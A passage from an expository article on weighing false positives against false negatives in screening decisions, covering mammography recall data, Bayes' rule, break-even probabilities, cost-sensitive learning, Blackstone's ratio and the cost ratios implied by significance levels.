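# Unequal Error Costs in Screening and Selection: Weighing False Discoveries Against Missed Opportunities

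## Selecting on imperfect evidence and the two ways to be wrong

Screening means deciding, on imperfect evidence, which of many candidates to select. A drug regulator screens new medicines, a funding agency screens grant proposals, an employer screens job applicants, and a radiologist screens mammograms for cancer. The screener cares about a quality that nobody can observe directly at the time, such as whether a drug works or a proposed project will succeed. The screener must instead rely on a score, such as a trial result or a reviewer's mark, that only roughly tracks that quality. Anyone who screens enough candidates will therefore select some bad ones and reject some good ones. A stricter standard lets through fewer bad candidates but rejects more good ones, and a laxer standard does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

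The two mistakes are rarely equally serious. Statisticians have studied how to weigh them since the 1930s, and doctors, economists and philosophers of science have faced the same question, often under other names.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) describes the problem in a form that covers most of these cases. Each candidate has a true merit, θ. The screener sees a measurement, y, which equals θ plus random noise, and must pick the candidates with the highest θ. A candidate is "good" if its θ is above some threshold, such as the cutoff for the top tenth. In other cases the hidden quality is a yes or no. "Good" means only "worth selecting", so for a radiologist deciding whom to call back, the good candidates are the women who have cancer.

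*Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* examined Dutch breast screening between 1999 and 2019. Among 799,747 repeat examinations, radiologists recalled 15,781 women for further tests. Of those recalls, 4,939 led to a diagnosis of breast cancer and 10,842 did not. Another 1,263 women got the all-clear but were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screen.

| | Cancer ("good") | No cancer ("bad") | Total |
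|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled (selected) | 4,939 true positives | 10,842 false positives | 15,781 |
| Not recalled (passed over) | 1,263 false negatives | 782,703 true negatives | 783,966 |
| Total | 6,202 | 793,545 | 799,747 |

A false positive, also called a false discovery or Type I error, is a bad candidate that the screener selects. A false negative, also called a missed opportunity or Type II error, is a good candidate that the screener passes over.

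The count of 1,263 false negatives is the least certain number in the table. When reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms, they judged that only 298 of these cancers had been visible; the others may have been too small to see, or not there yet. The count also leaves out 992 cancers that reviewers thought radiologists had missed at the previous screen, among the 4,711 that doctors confirmed promptly after a recall. Even so, these records are far better than those most screeners have. For many kinds of screening, the false-negative cell is blank. A funding agency, for example, follows the projects it funds but seldom learns what became of the ones it turned down.

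A loss function assigns a cost to every combination of decision and truth, which here means every cell of the table. The simplest version assigns zero to a correct decision, one unit to a false negative and ω units to a false positive. The cost ratio ω is therefore the cost of one false positive divided by the cost of one false negative. Gu and Koenker use a loss of this form, with a different letter for ω. For the Dutch programme the total loss is 10,842ω + 1,263, and the table does not determine ω. If a needless recall is a twentieth as bad as a missed cancer, the needless recalls contribute 542 units and the missed cancers 1,263. If it is a fifth as bad, the recalls contribute 2,168 units and outweigh the missed cancers.

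The value of ω depends on what happens after each mistake. A needless recall leads to a second round of images, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious weeks, whereas a missed tumour keeps growing, so most people would put ω well below one. If a regulator approves a useless or harmful drug, patients take it until someone notices, but most patients who go without a good drug the regulator rejected never learn what they lost. A funder who backs a weak proposal loses at most the grant, while one who rejects a strong proposal may lose a discovery worth many times that sum, or almost nothing if another funder steps in.

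Deciding whether to approve a screening test is itself a screening problem. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes how a US Food and Drug Administration committee weighed Galleri, a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Galleri had detected gallbladder cancer in a 54-year-old woman with no symptoms, but it had missed an early kidney cancer in a 51-year-old firefighter, which a scan found by chance. The committee split, and one member changed his vote twice.

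### The base rate and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of good candidates among all those screened. In the Dutch data it is 6,202 out of 799,747, or about 7.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The posterior probability is the probability that a candidate is good, given both the evidence and the base rate. It is about 31% for a recalled woman (4,939 out of 15,781) and about 1.6 in 1,000 for a woman given the all-clear.

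Anyone with the full table can read these figures off its rows. Usually the full table does not exist, and the screener knows only how the test behaves on good and on bad candidates, plus a guess at the base rate. Bayes' rule puts those pieces together:

P(good | selected) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of good candidates that the test selects, and f is the share of bad candidates that it selects. The Dutch figures are b = 0.78%, s = 79.6% and f = 1.37%. In 100,000 examinations, about 776 women have cancer, and radiologists recall 618 of them (79.6%). They also recall about 1,356 of the 99,224 women without cancer (1.37%). Of the 1,974 women recalled, 618 have cancer, or 31%.

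If cancer were ten times rarer and the radiologists equally skilled, they would recall 62 of the 78 women with cancer and about 1,365 women without it. The posterior probability of cancer after a recall would fall to about 4%. If cancer were instead ten times more common, that probability would rise to 83%. The same recall letter can therefore imply very different chances of cancer in different populations.

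The rate f is easy to confuse with the share of recalls that are false alarms. Dutch radiologists recalled fewer than 1.5% of healthy women, yet 69% of their recalls were false alarms, because healthy women outnumbered women with cancer by more than a hundred to one. The false discovery rate is the second kind of measure, the expected share of bad candidates among those selected.

Other screening programmes use different thresholds for recalling women. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*, an Australian study, reports 48.6 recalls per 1,000 repeat screens with digital equipment. Of these, 41.8 were false positives, which leaves about 7 true ones. The Dutch figures per 1,000 are 19.7 recalls, 13.6 false positives and 6.2 cancers found. The Australian programme recalled women at well over twice the Dutch rate and found slightly more cancers, but the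 two populations differ, so the gap doesn't show how many extra recalls it takes to find one more cancer. In the United States, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists recall 10–12% of women per round, against a usual target of roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes, and nearly half of American women who attend for ten years get at least one false positive. Some of that spread must come from differences in who attends and how often, and some probably comes from different views, seldom written down, about how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer detected.

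### Cutoffs, places and rankings

A sorted list of scores can be cut off at a chosen score, cut off after a fixed number of entries, or reported in full. These are different tasks, and an error means something different in each, but people tend to treat them as one because the list looks the same each time.

Cutting at a score means selecting every candidate that meets a fixed standard, however many do. Mammogram recall works this way, and so does drug approval, at least in principle. One candidate's strength does not affect whether another is selected.

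Cutting at a count means filling a fixed number of places, as when a funder has money for twenty grants. Whether a proposal succeeds then depends on what else came in that year. A fixed count also links the two kinds of error. If there are k places and G good candidates, the number of false negatives minus the number of false positives always equals G − k, whatever rule the screener uses. Replacing a bad pick with a rejected good candidate therefore removes one error of each kind.

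The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community launched in 2011, faced this task. After the first year it wanted the top 2% of its thousands of forecasters, and it chose those with the best scores so far. Bowen (2022), in *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies, economic mobility*, points out how badly that could go. If the forecasters were all about equally able and the differences in their scores were almost entirely luck, 98% of those chosen would not belong to the true top 2%. The number is just the base rate again: a score that carries no information leaves every candidate's posterior probability where it started, at 2%. (Here the number of places equals the number of good candidates, so each wrong pick also means exactly one deserving forecaster left out.)

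That is a limiting case, but errors can be common in more ordinary ones too. Gu and Koenker consider choosing the top tenth of candidates when true quality follows a bell curve and the measurement error is about as large as the real differences between candidates. Even a screener who knew every relevant distribution exactly and made no mistake of method might find that only about half of the candidates chosen belong in the top tenth.

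Different selection tasks can have the same subject. If the project had selected everyone it could place in the top 10% with reasonable confidence, however many people that was, it would have been applying a cutoff.

Publishing a ranking is a different problem because the publisher does not know which part of it people will use. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, used an experiment with roughly 84,000 fictitious applications to rank 97 large US employers by how much less often they contacted applicants with distinctively Black names than applicants with distinctively white ones. A regulator might look at the worst firms on such a list, a researcher studying good hiring practice might look at the best, and a job seeker might only want to compare two firms in the middle. It therefore makes sense to count errors by pairs of firms. The 97 firms make 4,656 pairs,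 and the ranking can put each pair in the right order, put it in the wrong order, or leave it tied. A tie gives up some information but avoids the risk of a wrong ordering, an option that does not exist when every candidate must be either accepted or rejected. Kline and colleagues' preferred ranking has only four grades, so many pairs are tied, and they expect it to put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order.

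### From two kinds of error to a loss function

The vocabulary of two errors goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that a probability calculation could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for rules of behaviour that would not lead the user wrong too often over a long run of cases. Such a rule can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. They used an old problem of Laplace's, about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, to explain why the two failures might matter differently. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks, but how to strike the balance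 "must be left to the investigator".

Neyman and Pearson's procedure limits the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis and then, among all tests within that limit, selects the one least likely to accept a false hypothesis. Researchers now call this limit the significance level. Setting it involves a judgment about how serious one error is relative to the other, but the calculation does not include the cost of either.

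A source of confusion in the terminology dates from this period. A Type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis, so it is a false positive only if the hypothesis being tested is that the candidate is bad. Birnbaum (1977) recalls a standard example in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample to decide whether to put the whole batch on the market. If the manufacturer tests the hypothesis that the batch is sound, a Type I error means discarding good lamps, which is a false negative.

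Neyman and Pearson also treated all errors of the same kind as equal. They said that if an error of the first kind is unavoidable, it does not matter which sample it falls on. But they added in a footnote that when accepted samples are used for some purpose and rejected ones are discarded, "other conceptions of relative value may be introduced", and the problem is no longer only to tell hypotheses apart. This describes screening fairly well, but they did not develop the point there.

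Abraham Wald, a mathematician from Vienna, reached the United States in 1938. His 1939 paper already contained the main ideas of statistical decision theory, including loss and risk functions, though not always under those names, as Schneeweiss (2005) notes in *Abraham Wald*. Earlier statisticians had built separate theories for estimating quantities and for testing hypotheses. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), Wald was the first to treat both formally as cases of one problem, deciding under uncertainty.

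In his 1941 lectures, published as *On the Principles of Statistical Inference* (Wald, 1942), Wald used a "weight function" to assign a number to every pairing of a decision with a possible truth. The number is zero if the decision is right and positive if it is wrong. Its expected value is the risk, and the statistician compares decision rules by their risks. In industrial production the weights can often be sums of money. In general, though, the choice of weights is "not a mathematical nor statistical" question and depends on the purpose of the investigation. Wald agreed with Neyman and Pearson on this point, but his method required the investigator to write the judgement down as numbers.

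One example in those lectures is effectively a screening problem, in which a statistician has noisy observations on p unknown averages and must decide which of them are zero. There are 2^p possible answers, more than a million for twenty candidates, and Wald used the case to show that testing and estimation did not cover everything statisticians needed. The lectures also contain an early result about the weight function. For a single simple hypothesis, where a uniformly best test exists at every level of strictness, changing the weight function changes only how strict the test should be. It does not change which evidence counts most heavily against the hypothesis.

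Wald brought the theory together in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, but left open what to do about the base rate. In 1941 he had doubted that anyone could meaningfully put numbers on prior beliefs, and preferred rules that minimize the worst possible risk. Herbert Robbins challenged this approach in 1951, as Gu and Koenker recount. In his example, each of many candidates has a true value of +1 or −1, and the screener sees one noisy score for each. Under the worst-case rule, the screener judges each candidate alone, as though the two values were equally common. But if most of the scores are well above zero, they are evidence that +1 is more common, and a screener who uses that evidence can make fewer errors overall. Robbins later gave the name empirical Bayes to this method of estimating the distribution of true quality from all the candidates together and then using it to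 judge each one.

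## The cost ratio and the break-even probability

A posterior probability, whether it comes from a known base rate or from Robbins's method of estimating one, does not yet tell the screener what to do. The loss function supplies the rest. Suppose a candidate is good with probability p. If the screener selects the candidate, the choice is wrong with probability 1 − p and then costs ω, so its expected cost is (1 − p)ω. If the screener passes the candidate over, the choice is wrong with probability p and then costs one unit, so its expected cost is p. Selecting is the cheaper choice when

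(1 − p)ω < p

Adding pω to both sides gives ω < p(1 + ω), and dividing by 1 + ω gives the rule:

p > ω/(1 + ω)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which selecting and rejecting have the same expected loss. The rule is simpler in terms of odds: the screener selects a candidate when p/(1 − p), the odds that the candidate is good, exceeds ω. A screener who thinks a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative should select only when the odds are better than nine to one, or the probability is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the candidate only has to be more likely good than bad. If a false negative is nine times as bad, a probability above 10% is enough, and the screener will knowingly select many candidates who are probably bad. In the Dutch mammography example, a radiologist who thought a needless recall was a twentieth as bad as a missed cancer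 would recall any woman whose chance of cancer was above 1 in 21.

The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of €500 and €10,000 lead to the same decisions as costs of 1 and 20. The absolute amounts matter for other questions, such as how much to spend on better evidence.

The expected costs of accepting and rejecting a candidate differ by (1 + ω) times the distance between p and the break-even probability, so making the wrong choice adds little expected cost when p is close to break-even. With ω = 1, rejecting a candidate who has a 52% chance of being good adds 0.04 units to the expected cost, while rejecting one with a 95% chance adds 0.9.

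### Measuring costs against the right decision

So far a correct decision has cost nothing. In practice it usually has costs and benefits of its own: a repaid loan earns interest, and a correct cancer diagnosis leads to treatment. The derivation still works with a cost in all four cells, and the ratio becomes

ω = [cost of selecting a bad candidate − cost of rejecting a bad candidate] / [cost of rejecting a good candidate − cost of selecting a good candidate]

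Each bracket is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one for the same candidate. Elkan (2001) worked out this general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for programs that sort cases into two classes. Both brackets must be positive for the evidence to affect the decision. For instance, if selecting a bad candidate costs no more than rejecting one, the screener should select everybody regardless of the evidence.

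Elkan also warned that it is easy to write down a cost table that makes no economic sense. The example was a table that came with a widely available set of German loan data:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 1 is the profit the bank gives up by turning away a good customer, and the 5 is the money it loses to a defaulter. Elkan objected that denying a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries in the first row, which covers denied loans, ought to be equal. To show the problem, Elkan imagined one applicant in each cell. The bank earns 1 from the good borrower and loses 5 to the defaulter, for a net loss of 4. With four good borrowers who all get loans, it earns 4. The bank is therefore 8 better off with the second group, but the table puts the groups' costs at 6 and 0, a difference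 of only 6.

The missing 2 units are the profit on two extra good applicants, since the first group contains two and the second contains four. The table records regret, which is the value lost compared with the best decision had the truth been known. Regret is measured from a different baseline for each kind of applicant, so it can't be used to compare the bank's profits across groups with different numbers of good applicants. Elkan is right about the accounting, but the table still gives the correct decision on each applicant. If the bank counts from its position before the decision, as Elkan recommends, a denial is worth 0, a repaid loan +1 and a default −5. Both versions give ω = 5 and a break-even probability of 5/6, or 83%.

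Decisions go wrong when someone mixes the two versions and counts the profit of 1 twice, as a benefit of lending and as a cost of refusing. The difference between lending to a good applicant and refusing one is then 2 instead of 1, so ω falls to 2.5 and the break-even probability to 71%. The bank will then lend to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, on whom it expects to lose half a unit (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5). A funder makes the same mistake by counting a discovery as a gain from funding a project and its loss as a cost of turning the project down.

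### A worked example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a screener has 1,000 candidates, each with a score, and 100 of them are good. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for bad candidates and 2 for good ones. The screener knows all this, but not which candidates are good.

Before seeing a score, the odds that a candidate is good are 100 to 900, or 1/9. A score of x multiplies those odds by the height of the good curve at x divided by the height of the bad curve at x. For these two curves that quotient is e^(2x − 2). The screener should select when the resulting odds exceed ω, so the cutoff solves

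(1/9) · e^(2x − 2) = ω

Taking logarithms gives

x = 1 + ½ ln(9ω)

For ω = 1/9, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is 1.00, halfway between the two means. About 143 of the 900 bad candidates (15.9%) and 84 of the 100 good ones (84.1%) score above the cutoff. The table gives the results for three values of ω, with the total cost in units of one missed good candidate.

| ω | Break-even probability | Cutoff | Bad candidates selected | Good candidates found | Good candidates missed | Total cost |
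|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 1.00 | 143 | 84 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.10 | 16 | 46 | 54 | 70 |
| 9 | 90% | 3.20 | 0.6 | 12 | 88 | 94 |

The scores, candidates and base rate are the same in every row, but the screener most worried about missing someone selects 227 candidates, while the one most worried about a bad pick selects 12. Selecting nobody would result in a total cost of 100 in each row. In the last row, using the scores lowers this cost by only 6 units, because the cost of a false positive is so high that very few scores justify selecting a candidate.

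Ignoring the cost ratio can be worse than ignoring the evidence. A screener who always selects candidates more likely to be good than bad uses the 2.10 cutoff. With that cutoff, the total cost is 56 units instead of 32 when ω is 1/9. When ω is 9, it is 199, about twice the cost of selecting nobody. Smaller errors in ω do less harm. If the true value is 1, the total rises from 70 to 74 when the screener uses 2, and to 76 when the screener uses ½.

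The 9 in the formula is the number of bad candidates for each good one. It multiplies ω, so a change in the base rate moves the cutoff in the same way as a change in the costs. Because bad candidates are so much more common, a candidate who scores 2, the average for good candidates, has only a 45% chance of being good. In general, if the two means are d standard deviations apart and the base rate is b, the cutoff is d/2 + (1/d) ln(ω(1 − b)/b). When d is larger, the evidence separates good candidates from bad ones better, and a given change in the cost ratio moves the cutoff less.

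Psychologists call this set-up signal detection theory and use it to study how people and animals tell similar sights or sounds apart. The best cutoff is where the two curves cross after each is scaled by its base rate and by the reward at stake. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* uses that point as a benchmark for animals' choices. In *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) review earlier experiments and report that people move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough when the two correct answers earn unequal rewards. People come closer to the best cutoff when the base rate changes, but they often still fall short. Animals sometimes move their cutoff too far.

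### When costs do not add up and candidates are not separate

The rule assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs for each candidate, which isn't always true. A company that needs one working drug loses little by missing a second. Suppose it has three candidates, each with an independent 50% chance of working, and ω is 1/3. The break-even probability is 25%, so under the rule it should develop all three. But the third matters only if it works and the first two fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. The expected cost of a bad pick is 0.5 × 1/3, or about 17% of the cost of a miss, so the company should stop at two. Costs can also grow faster than the number of errors, as when a clinic can handle fifty needless biopsies but not five hundred.

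Within each decision, the rule uses average costs and ignores how widely they vary. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a commuter choosing between cycling and driving. Cycling is worth 100 points on a dry day but loses 10 in light rain and 90 in heavy rain. Light and heavy rain are equally likely, so cycling in the rain loses 50 on average. Driving is worth 100 points on a wet day and loses 50 on a dry one. The wrong choice is therefore 150 points worse than the right one in either weather, so ω is 1 and the break-even chance of a dry day is 50%. If it rains on half of all days, the two options tie at 25 points each. A commuter who particularly dreads the 90-point loss will still prefer to drive, and would need to include that dread in the costs for the rule to reflect it.

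As long as costs add up, the expected total is the sum of the individual expected costs, even if the candidates' outcomes are linked. Links do change the spread of results. Ten candidates that each have an 80% chance of being good will include two bad ones on average. The chance that all ten are bad is about one in ten million if they are independent, but one in five if they all rest on the same disputed finding and are either all good or all bad. The break-even rule gives the same answer in both cases, which is fine for a screener who cares about long-run averages but dangerous for one who could not survive ten failures at once. If the candidates are linked and one fails, the screener should also revise the other nine probabilities before deciding on them.

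A fixed number of places ties the decisions together more directly. With ω = 1 the worked example yields 62 candidates worth selecting. If there are only 20 places, the screener takes the 20 highest scores, and the cutoff rises to about 2.90. The last candidate chosen then has about an 83% chance of being good, and many with a better than even chance lose out. The break-even probability no longer sets the cutoff, though it can still show that some places should stay empty in a poor year. (If the stakes differ between candidates, as they do when card payments of different sizes might be fraudulent, each candidate has its own ω and the highest scores may not be the right ones to take.)

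### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule also assumes that the probability estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the candidates given a probability of 40% turn out to be good. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) gives an example about detecting osteoarthritis. Patients fall into three equal groups whose true chances of having the disease are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.75. A missed case costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, so ω is ½ and the break-even probability is 1/3. With that cutoff, the doctor flags the second and third groups, at an average cost of 0.383 per patient. With a cutoff of 0.5, the doctor flags only the third group and the average cost is 0.450, so using the break-even cutoff instead lowers the cost by about 15%.

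Suppose the doctor relies on an overconfident model, one that pushes every probability away from one half. It gives the middle group a probability of 0.229 instead of the true 0.40. The threshold of 1/3 is still correct, but 0.229 is below it, so the doctor no longer flags those patients. The average cost goes back to 0.450, which wipes out the whole saving.

The overconfident model still ranks the three groups correctly. It triples the logarithm of the odds, so a true probability of 1/3 comes out as 1/9. A doctor who knew this could move the cutoff to 0.11 and recover the full saving. Naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple prediction programs, also tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme but rankings that are right. For these, Elkan recommended trying different cutoffs on cases with known outcomes and keeping the one that works best. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome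 Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model that inflates its probabilities but preserves their order loses value if the user keeps a cutoff chosen before the distortion. Choosing a new cutoff avoids that loss, though it cannot correct a wrong order.

As the mammography example showed, a probability that is right at one base rate is wrong at another. Elkan's formula converts it by multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. If the base rate in the worked example is 1% instead of 10%, the multiplier is (1/99) ÷ (1/9), or 1/11, and a score of 2.10 means about an 8% chance of being good instead of 50%. The conversion works only if the distribution of scores within each group, good and bad, stays the same.

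Machine-learning practitioners sometimes change the base rate in their training data. A standard program chooses the more likely class, which amounts to a cutoff of 50%. To make it use the break-even probability instead, they multiply the number of bad examples by ω. Elkan proved that this multiplier is correct but advised against the practice for two common methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because changing the mix does little to improve them. It is simpler to train on the original data, estimate the probabilities, and then apply the break-even cutoff.

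Random error in assessments can worsen a programme's screening while making its participants look better on average. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, consider a screener who compares a noisy assessment with a cutoff. They prove that if the number selected is fixed, scaling up the noise never raises the average true value of those selected. If the cutoff is fixed, more noise never reduces the total loss from mistakes, but it can raise the average value of those selected. This happens when the cutoff is low, because noise then excludes more candidates than it admits, and many of those it excludes are only just worth selecting. With normally distributed values and independent errors, the average rises at first if a noise-free screener would select more than about 80% of candidates.

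Several 2026 studies tested whether language models follow the rule. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 model configurations 1,248 emergency-triage cases. They asked separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, with stated values of ω from 1/100 to 100. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. The Claude models adjusted their recommendations in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs unless they could reason first. Most models were poorly calibrated but ranked the cases well, so a cutoff chosen from cases that doctors had reviewed could correct much of the error.

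Smaller models often failed to act on their own estimates. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing each choice. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Training reduced the error for all six, though less so for unfamiliar kinds of description. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields, expressing the same cutoff as a probability, a pair of error costs or a bet. The wording made little difference to the strongest model's decisions, but weaker models often required a higher probability before they would act on a bet.

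## Cost ratios, error ratios and significance levels

The break-even rule needs a value for ω, but few institutions state one. A court is more likely to say how many guilty people it would let go to protect one innocent person, and a drug regulator to ask for significance at the 5% level. People often read such figures as cost ratios, which can leave them with a much stricter or much laxer standard than they wanted.

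### Blackstone's ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, mention two other ratios, John Fortescue's twenty to one and Matthew Hale's five to one. A criminal court selects people for punishment, so in screening terms the "good" candidates are the guilty ones. A wrongful conviction is a false positive and a wrongful acquittal is a false negative.

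If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, ω is 10 and the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. Many lawyers have gone a step further and assumed that a 91% standard will produce about ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Pi and colleagues quote an American judge, Jack Weinstein, who wrote in 1978 that a 95% standard means we would rather see twenty guilty people go free than have more than one innocent person convicted. (The odds at 95% are 19 to 1, so he was rounding.)

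DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that this step is a mistake. The number of wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction also depends on what share of defendants are guilty and on how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. A 91% standard can therefore lead to any ratio of errors, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals.

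The example with 1,000 candidates shows how large the gap can be. With ω = 9, the screener misses 88 good candidates and selects 0.6 bad ones on average, or about 140 misses per false positive. With ω = 1, there are still more than three misses per false positive. With ω = 1/9, the two ratios agree only because the cutoff falls exactly halfway between the two groups, so the same share of each is misclassified.

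The same formula works for a court. The table below assumes 1,000 defendants and a court that convicts whenever the probability of guilt is above 10/11. The strength of the evidence is the distance between the average scores of guilty and innocent defendants, in standard deviations.

| Share guilty | Strength of evidence | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction |
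|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 15.7 | 529 | 34 |
| 80% | 2 | 14.5 | 235 | 16 |
| 99% | 2 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

In the last row, almost every defendant is above the 91% mark before trial, and weak evidence seldom moves anyone below it. So the court convicts nearly all of the ten innocent defendants, even though it applies Blackstone's ratio of costs perfectly.

Blackstone's ten to one has an exact meaning for borderline cases. Suppose eleven defendants each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty. If the court acquits all eleven, on average it frees ten guilty people and spares one innocent person. Someone for whom ω is 10 would be indifferent between acquitting them all and convicting them all. The saying therefore describes a trade that a court should be willing to make at the margin. A count of the court's errors over a year also covers all the other cases,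 most of which are far from the margin.

A screener could instead aim for the error ratio directly, but this can raise the total cost of errors. In the 1,000-candidate example, a cutoff of about 2.40 gives nine misses per false positive, with 66 good candidates missed and 7.3 bad ones selected. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss, the total cost is 131 units, compared with 94 at the break-even cutoff and 100 if nobody is selected. A candidate right at the 2.40 cutoff has only a 65% chance of being good, but at these costs a candidate should have at least a 90% chance to be selected.

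It is also strange to want a particular error ratio for its own sake. A court that acquits five guilty people for every innocent person it convicts could reach Blackstone's ratio of ten to one by releasing, at random, five more guilty people per innocent person convicted. DeKay concluded that probability thresholds are fine and that the problem is wanting a particular error ratio. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) also calls setting the standard of proof from Blackstone's ratio ill-conceived. It proposes comparing the risk that an innocent person is convicted of a serious crime with the risk of becoming a victim of crime.

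In a 1970 Supreme Court case about the standard of proof, Justice John Harlan kept the costs of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separate from how often each occurs. He wrote that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, and added only, correctly, that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones. DeKay points out that later commentators credited him with the stronger claim that the standard guarantees more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions.

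None of this shows whether ten is a sensible value of ω, because that is a question about costs, which no count of past errors could answer. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that the principle gained its standing largely because death was once the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history gives no good reason to keep it now.

### What a 5% significance level leaves open

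A one-sided 5% test sets the cutoff at the score that only 5% of candidates with no merit would reach. In the 1,000-candidate example, that cutoff is 1.64. The test then selects 45 of the 900 bad candidates (5%) and 64 of the 100 good ones, so 41% of the 109 candidates selected are bad.

Someone who takes "5%" to mean that only one in twenty selected candidates is bad is therefore wrong by a factor of eight. The same confusion can arise with the Dutch mammograms, but here it leads to a second mistake, which is to conclude that anyone who uses a 5% test must think a false positive nineteen times as bad as a miss. The nineteen comes from wrongly assuming that each selected candidate has a 95% chance of being good, or odds of 19 to 1.

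To find the ω that justifies the cutoff, the screener has to look at the lowest-scoring candidate selected. A candidate who scores exactly 1.64 has a 29% chance of being good, or odds of 0.40 to 1, and a local false discovery rate of 71%. The 5% cutoff is therefore right for a screener who thinks a false positive is 0.40 times as bad as a miss. A screener with ω = 19 who used it would select far too many candidates.

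The implied cost ratio changes with the base rate, although the level stays at 5%:

| Base rate | Bad candidates selected | Good candidates selected | Share of selected who are bad | Chance that the last one selected is good | Implied ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 6.4 | 89% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 45 | 64 | 41% | 29% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 25 | 319 | 7% | 78% | 3.6 |

The cutoff would fit ω = 19 only if about 84% of the candidates were good to begin with, and few people would screen such a group so strictly.

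The number 19 can also come from a respectable argument that does not involve misreading the 5%. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, describes a screener who knows nothing about the base rate and prepares for the worst case. Every false positive costs K units and every miss costs one, however large or small the mistake. A candidate with no merit passes the test with probability α, the significance level, so the expected loss from bad candidates can be as high as Kα. A candidate who is better than worthless by a hair counts as good, but passes hardly more often than a worthless one. The screener misses such a candidate with a probability of nearly 1 − α. The two worst cases are equal when Kα = 1 − α, which gives

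α = 1/(K + 1)

A 5% test is then right for K = 19, and a 1% test for K = 99.

This calculation handles candidates that are only slightly better poorly, because it counts missing a drug that would help one patient in a million as heavily as missing a cure. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, calls this calculation the textbook way to motivate a one-sided test and lists the equal treatment of large and tiny errors among its problems.

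### Asymmetric regret and the weight of 102 to 1

The obvious fix is to make the cost of a mistake grow with its size. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) does this for a planner choosing between an existing treatment, whose results are known, and a new one that has been through a single trial. Let τ be the true advantage of the new treatment. The trial gives an estimate of τ with normally distributed error and standard error σ. The planner adopts the new treatment if the estimate exceeds a cutoff T.

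If τ is negative, adopting the treatment loses |τ|. If τ is positive, rejecting it loses τ. Before the trial, the expected regret is the size of that loss times the chance of making the mistake:

- for a harmful treatment, |τ| × P(estimate > T)
- for a beneficial treatment, τ × P(estimate ≤ T)

In both cases the regret is small at the extremes. A slightly harmful treatment passes fairly often but does little damage, and a very harmful one would do a lot of damage but almost never passes. Regret is greatest for effects of intermediate size. If h is the size of the effect in standard errors, t is the cutoff in standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the worst regrets are

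worst regret from adopting = σ × the maximum over h of h·Φ(−h − t)

worst regret from rejecting = σ × the maximum over h of h·Φ(t − h)

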